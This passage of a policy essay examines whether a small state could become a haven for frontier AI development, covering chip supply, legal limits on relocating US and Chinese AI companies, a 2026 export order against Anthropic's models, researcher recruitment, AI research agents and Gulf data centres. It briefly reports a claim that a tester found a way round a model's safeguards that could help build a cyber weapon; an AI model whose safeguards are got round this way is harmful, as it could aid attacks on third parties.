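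The harder problem is getting enough chips. China's largest foundry, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory further limit supply, because China's own memory makers are still catching up. Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can supply, and a foreign haven would have to compete with them.

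American export controls may also apply to Chinese AI chips, because Chinese factories still use American machines. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating those controls. A state-owned company in a haven might ignore the warning, but a developer with American customers, investors or cloud contracts could not.

A haven that bought from Huawei would also depend on the Chinese government, which could stop exports or attach conditions to them. China has binding AI rules and might not want a foreign developer to use Chinese chips for work it restricts at home. It might still supply a haven if doing so weakened American influence or gave Chinese companies access to the developer's research.

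## Could an existing frontier company leave its home country?

A haven that struggles to obtain chips and researchers could instead try to attract a company that already has them. The US government probably has the power to stop an American developer from leaving with its assets, though it might not always want to. In 2026 China blocked the sale of an AI company that had already moved to Singapore, and it reportedly limits foreign travel by its leading AI researchers.

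### The argument that American companies can't leave

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a four-step argument about a company that wants to escape American government power altogether, perhaps because of strict federal rules or because the government has turned against it.

1. *The president can block the move.* Shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them, so the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest.
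2. *The company couldn't leave in secret.* It would have to move hundreds or thousands of people and a great deal of money and hardware.
3. *It couldn't afford to leave without its American assets.* It would lose its chips, banks, investors and model weights, and with them its place at the frontier.
4. *The government would want to stop it.* Officials of both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

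### Powers over chips, money and weights

The government's power over chips is the most secure part of the argument. The president can change which exports need a licence without asking Congress, and breaking the rules is a crime.

The president can use IEEPA's power over money only after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and an American company's wish to leave is not obviously one. Redwood Research expects this condition to be easy to meet, because presidents and courts have interpreted it broadly. Nearly any move would involve foreign banks or landlords, so the law could stop even a company that left all its chips behind. A court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which also relied on IEEPA, but that ruling probably changes little for relocation, because tariffs are taxes and blocking a move would be a ban.

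The law on model weights is less settled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that IEEPA does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a company suing the government has argued that AI models fall under this exception. The EAR also exclude software that its maker has distributed widely. A company could perhaps use that exclusion by publishing its weights before it left, but then its rivals would have them too. Secret weights are easier to control, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself.

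### Leaving secretly, or without the assets

Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand. At 3,000 chips a batch, moving the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would take 580 shipments of H100s, or about 230 of the newer GB200s. OpenAI also rents most of its chips, so American cloud companies would have to help move them and would risk prosecution themselves.

One employee could copy the weights much more easily. Redwood Research answers that a very capable model appearing abroad without a long training run would look suspicious, and that the government could then arrest the company's leaders. The threat of arrest would deter only people within reach of American courts.

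A company might instead give up its American assets and rely on chips in other countries. Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's chips are. But the big campuses at Abilene, New Carlisle and Memphis, which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use, are all in the United States. The whole data centre at Sines in Portugal would give a departing company less than 3% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

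The company would also still be bound by its spending commitments. About $680 billion of the commitments Anthropic first disclosed were unconditional and could not be terminated. Any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse the company as a customer, so even paying salaries would be difficult.

Moving only the legal seat would be much cheaper. A company could register in Europe and keep renting American chips over the internet, but the US government could then require the company's cloud providers to cut off its access.

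**Gradual moves** are harder to rule out. If a company quadrupled its computing power in a year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and put all the new capacity abroad, three-quarters of the total would be outside the United States without any existing chips being moved. The company could also hire mainly through foreign subsidiaries, and no single step would look like a departure. Redwood Research expects a political backlash even to a slow move. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but it has been dropped.

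The company would still have to find the power. Tripling OpenAI's 2025 capacity using only foreign sites would take another 3.8 GW, about a fifth of the electricity Norway generates. The US government could still restrict chips for those sites.

New companies avoid most of these problems, because staff can leave the country even if their employer can't. Redwood Research doubts that these people would remember enough to compete with their former employers, but Anthropic's history suggests that they sometimes could. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and about three years later its models were among the best available. However, Anthropic did this in the United States, with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

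The French developer Mistral is a better test of what people can do abroad. Three researchers who had worked at Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in Paris in 2023, and the US government did not try to stop them. Yet *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August 2026) still described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead. The kind of new company a haven could most easily attract would therefore probably start some way behind the frontier, even with enough good researchers.

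### Would the US government want to stop a move?

The US government has allowed some chip sales to China and supported large data centres in the Gulf, but Redwood Research thinks this doesn't show that it would tolerate a company moving to a friendly country. Chip sales earn money for American companies and can make other countries depend on American technology. The government can also stop the sales later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. The essay compares such a departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

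These are good reasons for a government to object, but no leading American developer has tested whether it would. A move to an ally would be the hardest to oppose. Even then, the American government could prosecute the company's leaders or cut off its cloud services without punishing the whole host country. It has pressured allies before, for example to make European companies comply with American sanctions on Iran.

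A president who disliked a strict AI law passed by Congress might let companies move abroad to escape it. But that president could instead enforce the law weakly, which would give companies less reason to leave. The government might also be more willing to lose a company it regarded as an opponent.

Anthropic came close to leaving the United States in 2026. In February it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using its products.

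A German politician, Matthias Mieves, then proposed bringing Anthropic to Europe, with a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich and a new group of European investors. According to DW's *AI* (2026), Mieves admitted that the plan would probably fail. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, said it was "not like they can pack their cases and jump on a plane", because Anthropic depended on American investors, cloud companies and capital markets. He thought a European laboratory run jointly with Anthropic would be more realistic.

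In June, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore a similar idea. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that Pröll did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, an ownership stake or something else. Anthropic has since filed to list its shares in the United States.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

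Pröll was responding to the first American use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

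Officials used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. They don't have to consult the public first.

The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

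The order had a doubtful legal basis. It relied partly on the rule that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Fable's users receive its answers, not its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law did not clearly cover it.

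These doubts would matter less if a company tried to relocate. Copying the weights to a server in another country would send the technology itself abroad, which is much closer to an ordinary export.

About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reported. He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

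The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for approval before releasing the model widely in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI's announcement supports at least part of that view. The government finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

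A frontier company that stays in the United States is therefore subject to more control than the country's published laws suggest. Anthropic obeyed a questionable order within hours, and the government needed no new law to issue it. Opening a research office in London or Zurich would not have protected the company, because the order covered foreign staff wherever they worked. The government can also pressure individual employees. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company warned in its listing documents of "targeted immigration or visa actions" in response to its positions on AI policy. American officials approved 219 of its workers for skilled-worker (H-1B) visas from fiscal year 2021 to 2026.

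A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if the government could switch it off. If the government used this power often, other states would have more reason to fund their own developers, including any willing to start a new company abroad.

### China's limits on leaving

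The clearest case of a Chinese AI company leaving the country is Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A Chinese company founded it in 2022 and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after an investment led by the American firm Benchmark Capital. Around the end of 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion.

Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026. In March they barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On April 27, China's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports.

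Chinese authorities could claim jurisdiction over Meta's purchase of Manus because Manus had built its product in Beijing and Wuhan, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The sale appeared to have closed already, so it was unclear how the companies would carry out the order to reverse it. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was meant to discourage similar deals. Manus cancelled the sale in August and was operating independently again under its founders by September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

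Moving its legal seat and main team to Singapore did not free Manus from China's controls. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Manus does not train frontier models, so the case shows how far those controls extend beyond China's leading developers.

China has also restricted travel by people who have not tried to move their companies. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. By mid-2026, people working on important AI projects at private companies needed permission to leave the country, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules apply to founders, top researchers, engineers and executives at companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

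China's investment rules that took effect on July 1 add another barrier. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains that they limit sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders when this would involve technology that China bans from export. Fu Fangjian, a finance scholar quoted in Singapore Management University's *China introduces new regulations*, thinks the Manus case partly prompted the rules but does not see them as a general turn against foreign investment. China's securities regulator is also steering companies away from listing through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

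An American researcher can normally leave to start a company abroad, but a leading Chinese researcher may need official permission even to travel. It would therefore be harder for a haven to build a new company around Chinese staff than around American staff.

### Threats to leave

Redwood Research concludes that American companies can't credibly use relocation to bargain with the federal government. In the best-known cases, AI companies have threatened to leave a market or an American state.

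In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened a Dublin office, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing in part that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly objecting that it regulated models according to their size rather than how people used them. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier AI, SB 53, and OpenAI stayed in San Francisco.

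In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The next month, California's attorney general allowed the restructuring after winning several concessions, and OpenAI said it would stay in the state.

Some American companies move between states. After a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Musk moved the legal seats of SpaceX and Tesla to Texas. These moves changed which state's company law applied, but they didn't take the factories or any export-controlled technology out of the country.

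A threat to leave can still work if lawmakers believe it or don't want to risk testing it. It's unclear from the California cases how much influence such threats have, since Newsom gave other reasons for the veto and OpenAI accepted conditions on its restructuring. Companies that can't easily leave also have more reason to shape the rules at home. They can ask the federal government to override state laws, as OpenAI did in 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI.

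Lancieri and his co-authors describe this as a contest at two levels. Governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to help their own industries, while companies try to influence those rules or choose the most favourable ones. If companies can choose freely which rules apply to them, they can play governments off against each other. If every government imposes its own rules on anyone who sells in its market, companies lose that advantage and must meet many different requirements.

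The paper also predicts that national rivalry will push states towards isolation. The American order against Anthropic and China's travel restrictions both fit this. Such measures make it harder for an existing company to move to a haven, but they give other countries a reason to develop AI that neither government can withhold.

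## Would enough researchers move?

An established company would struggle to leave the United States or China, so a haven would probably have to recruit researchers individually or in small groups. A few hundred people could be enough, and several small states have the money to hire them. Getting enough people with the right experience to come at about the same time is harder.

### How many people does frontier work take?

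OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. Palazzolo's organisation chart in *OpenAI* still showed roughly 4,500 in July, so either hiring was slow or the chart used an old count. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June, according to a weaker source, Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*.

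Most of these people don't train models. OpenAI's planned jobs were in product development, engineering, research and sales. Even its research organisation includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts them all as "researchers". A haven that hosted only AI development could do without the sales staff and much of the customer support.

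Leading developers were also much smaller until recently. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, and Anthropic began that year with 85, as Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*. Chinese developers have stayed fairly small.

| Developer | People | Date | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | February 2023 | All employees |
| DeepSeek | About 150 | December 2024 | Researchers and engineers credited on its V3 model |
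| Z.ai | 883 | June 2025 | All employees |
| MiniMax | 385 | September 2025 | All employees |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 | March 2026 | All employees |
| Anthropic | About 5,000 | June 2026 | All employees |

The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from their listing documents, and both companies have probably grown since. About three-quarters of their employees worked in research and development.

No developer publishes how many of its staff could run a large training job, but author lists give a rough idea. DeepSeek credited 150 researchers and engineers, plus separate groups for data annotation and for business and compliance. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 listed more than 500 contributors, roughly 200 of whom worked on the model for most of the project.

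The core technical work would therefore probably take about 150 to 300 people. They would prepare the data, write the software that divides training among thousands of chips, design the reinforcement learning tasks and test the results. Engineers who keep the cluster running, data specialists and administrators would bring the total to between 400 and 900, judging by the staff numbers at MiniMax and Z.ai. A team of that size could build a model some months behind the frontier. It is much less certain that it could keep up with OpenAI or Anthropic, which both have thousands of staff and far more compute.

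### Where top researchers come from and where they work

The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It defined a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. 47% came from China and 18% from the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. About 30% worked in all other countries combined. Among the top 2% of researchers, 57% worked in the United States.

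*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging figure for countries other than the United States and China. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 either come from one of these countries or now work in one. The memo, from the University of Oxford and other institutions, argues that mid-sized economies should build frontier models together. Its list of researchers comes from a Google Scholar search on October 25, 2025, for the most-cited people tagged "machine learning".

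The "or" makes 87 a very generous count, since it includes both a British researcher who has spent twenty years in California and an American who works in Toronto. The figure shows that many prominent researchers have some tie to another country, but not how many work in one or would return.

Citation counts are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. Citations accumulate over decades, so they favour senior academics and people who wrote well-known older papers. Researchers choose their own Google Scholar tags, and some have no profile. Most importantly, leading developers now publish little about their methods and, as Abecassis and colleagues themselves note, rely on trade secrets. An engineer who has run several very large training jobs may therefore have few recent publications to cite.

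In 2025 researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. A country can therefore train its own frontier researchers, but China had a huge supply of engineering graduates. Iceland or Bhutan would have to recruit nearly all of their researchers from abroad.

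### What draws researchers and what keeps them

Good researchers want computing power, because without it they can't test their ideas. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the people Meta was recruiting asked for as many GPUs and as few subordinates as possible. But Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta, despite its computing power, had struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers.

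Meta responded that summer by offering some researchers packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Many accepted, but at least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. A year later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still had a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress. A haven would attempt something similar without Meta's existing staff.

**Pay** should be affordable for a rich haven. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Matching that for 250 people would cost $375 million a year, less than 1% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai pay far less, each averaging roughly $165,000 a year per employee, based on their disclosed staff costs divided by headcount. However, shares in OpenAI or Anthropic may gain value, and a new company in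 a haven would have to offer more cash to make up for the extra risk.

**Colleagues** matter because much of the knowledge needed for training is unwritten. If a model's error rate jumps during a run, the team has to judge whether the cause is bad data, a faulty chip or a software bug, and whether to restart from an earlier saved copy. Published papers describe the methods that worked and seldom mention the many that failed. Each person also knows only part of the process. OpenAI has lost several senior technical leaders in recent years and carried on because hundreds of others knew how its systems worked, but a new team would have no such reserve.

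Researchers often move in groups, and employers sometimes open offices where they already work. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened an office there. Meta hired the same three about six months later.

The Gulf states have had some success recruiting academics. Eric Xing left Carnegie Mellon University to lead Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and Jürgen Schmidhuber took charge of an AI programme at Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology while keeping a post in Switzerland. But despite generous funding and a local campus, the Abu Dhabi university opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, evidently because it found some people easier to hire where they already lived.

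Family ties explain part of this reluctance. A researcher's partner may have a career, and their children may be settled in school. A small state may have few suitable jobs for the partner, and no second AI employer for the researcher if the first job goes badly. Long-term residence permits help, but Gulf states rarely grant citizenship.

### Has American visa policy driven researchers away?

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers outside the United States. The leading developers can afford this for the people they most want to hire, but universities and startups often can't. Other governments saw a chance to attract skilled workers. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers that October, and in November Canada announced a faster immigration route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than a thousand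 researchers from abroad.

The US government gave foreign researchers another reason for concern in June 2026, when its order against Anthropic cut the company's foreign staff off from its two best models. A similar order could stop a foreign researcher's work at an American developer overnight.

There is still little evidence that researchers are leaving American institutions in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, despite years of worsening relations between the two countries. A few prominent people have left for Chinese companies, including Wu Yonghui, who moved from Google to ByteDance. New visa barriers may have more effect on students and younger researchers who have yet to arrive, but keeping them out would help a haven only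 after several years.

Abecassis and colleagues hope that countries could "call home" leading researchers with good salaries, enough compute and a project they believed in. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a blog version of the memo, adds that many prominent scientists dislike today's model of fast development behind closed doors. This is probably true of some, but it would do little to help a regulatory haven recruit them, since people who want more public oversight have little reason to work somewhere with less. A haven might instead attract researchers who think the rules at home hold back useful work.

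### What could legally stop them?

An American researcher doesn't normally need permission to take a job abroad, and most agreements not to work for a competitor are unenforceable under California law. In Britain such agreements can be valid, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff away from rivals for up to a year on full pay. AI changes so fast that a researcher's knowledge is much less valuable after a year's wait.

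Trade-secret law forbids people to take or disclose an employer's confidential information, but they may still use their general skills. It is unclear which category covers a researcher's memory of which training methods worked. Theft is much easier to prove when someone has copied files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while building a business in China.

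A lawsuit can delay a researcher's move before the court decides the case. In 2025 xAI accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before joining OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI there. The host country's courts might refuse to enforce such an order. The United Arab Emirates, unlike Norway, also has no extradition treaty with the United States. But a researcher who relied on these protections might never be able to return safely to the United States, and the new employer would risk lawsuits wherever it sold its products.

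The US government can also restrict what its citizens and permanent residents do abroad. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers when the rule came in. The government would need a new rule to stop Americans from training models in Iceland, but the chip rule is a clear precedent. China already restricts its leading AI staff more directly, by requiring many of them to get permission before they go abroad.

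These limits make it legally risky for a haven to recruit a whole team from one developer, which is what it would most like to do. Hiring a few people from each of several developers is safer, but they would need time to learn to work together.

### Could AI agents do the missing work?

A haven short of researchers could try to replace some of them with AI agents. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well this works inside a frontier developer. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

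Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so these tasks don't represent everything a researcher does. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and some of the improvement may have come from people learning which ones to hand over. In its earlier September report, OpenAI said it used an AI program to judge whether a task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person, and that it left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

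*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. A haven could therefore probably manage with fewer people watching its cluster overnight, while still needing good engineers to write the software.

The Rundown AI also describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months' access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, that would let a core team of 250 shrink to 150. But the respondents had experienced colleagues to rely on, and they criticised the agents' research judgement. Interviewees said humans came up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

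### Can AI choose good experiments?

If AI agents could supply judgement as well as labour, a haven would need far fewer experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this judgement, namely deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

They wrote eight new research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist harmful prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results. Every run used the same coding agent, so a model couldn't score well just because it wrote better code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100.

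Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the problems under the same conditions. At least two tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

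Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

This is strong evidence that AI can replace some expert judgement on small, well-defined problems. Frontier development is much larger and messier. The training run worked out earlier takes about 70 million chip-hours, more than a million times the chip-hours allowed for one attempt. The test problems also had a fast, reliable way to score each result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few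 problems the drop could be due to chance.

The study gave every model its problem to solve, whereas a developer has to decide which problems to fund. It also found weaknesses in how models interpreted results. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. None of the 540 model submissions that the study classified contained a wholly new idea, but neither did the human submissions, so problems this small may not have required originality. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents performed poorly on broader research, but does not settle whether this will hold back progress.

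### A haven would need access to the agents

The companies a haven would be trying to catch own the best agents and use them too. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Agents could therefore help a haven build a team without helping it catch up.

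Using them heavily is expensive but affordable. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use at $2,400 a day in October, at the prices customers pay. For 200 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to $120 million annually.

Access is less secure. An American provider could close the haven's accounts, or the US government could order it to, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Providers can also make their models refuse certain work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal problems.

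A haven could avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own chips. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If the lag in research judgement were also six months, the three-month doubling time would leave an open-weight model with about a quarter of Opus 5.5's multiplier, or roughly 0.6. The haven's agents would then choose experiments less efficiently than human experts.

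## What have small and mid-sized states hosted or built so far?

Several small and mid-sized states host data centres large enough to train a frontier model, or are building them. Foreign companies are the known or intended users of most of this computing power, and none of the host states has produced a frontier model of its own. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. It has money, gas and a government that wants to host AI computing, but its main campus was not yet running in early December 2026, almost nineteen months after the project was launched.

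### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Under the arrangement described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. Its computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon). The two governments promised to check who the customers were and to stop anyone from passing the chips on.

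To get the chips, the Emirates also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and begun removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, so these were in effect commitments by the state.

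In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the full 35,000 would equal about 88,000 H100e, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster expected to cost $30 billion. In December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that G42 had finished the two buildings that will hold the cluster's first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it.

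Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have 250,000 H100e running on December 1, 2026, but that date now looks slightly early. It projects that the site will reach 2 million H100e at the start of 2028. The policy analyst Anton Leicht wrote in his 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* that the whole country might reach about 2 million by the end of 2026 if everything went well. Even a rich and determined state is therefore more than a year behind that best-case forecast.

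At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). This matches the consumption figure given earlier, since 5 GW running all year would use 43.8 TWh, or 25% of the 174.5 TWh the Emirates used in 2025. The first 200 MW would use only about 1%.

The campus also lacks a confirmed tenant. OpenAI had planned to take 20% of the capacity, but in September 2026 it still hadn't signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Two days later the Financial Times reported, according to the Russian agency Prime, that OpenAI had paused its plans to rent there. OpenAI had just told Reuters that it was making good progress on infrastructure in the Emirates.

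OpenAI still has dealings with Abu Dhabi. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), it signed agreements there in November on energy, investment and government uses of AI, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion. The Emirates may end up mattering more to OpenAI as an investor and customer than as a host.

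### The attacks of March 2026

OpenAI's hesitation followed Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

The damage lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline, and the company gave no date for restoring service. Most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

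An AI developer could protect its work in the same way, by keeping copies of its model abroad, but it could not replace the chips as easily. At the $30 billion per gigawatt quoted for Stargate UAE, the first 200 MW would cost about $6 billion, and a developer that lost that capacity would have to find other chips while supply is tight.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

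The Emirates is now redesigning the project. Four of Reuters' sources said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. The first phase should continue at its current site, with extra protection. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and sites inside the northern mountains for the most sensitive data. The Straits Times notes that Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how much it would add to the cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it was continually reviewing the details.

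Splitting the campus across several sites would limit what one attack could destroy, but each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and air defence.

### Johor, Batam, Sines and Saudi Arabia

Malaysia already hosts more AI computing power at one site than the Emirates expects from its first 200 MW. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for four sites. The projections come from the mid-2026 version of its dataset, so some of the projected dates have passed.

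| Site | Estimated H100e | Projected H100e | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | 280,000 (April 2026) | 490,000 (October 2026) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 (May 2026) | None given | Oracle | Not listed |
| Start Campus, Sines, Portugal | 32,000 (April 2026) | 470,000 (September 2027) | Nscale | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 (November 2025) | 250,000 (December 2026); 2 million (January 2028) | G42 | OpenAI (planned) |

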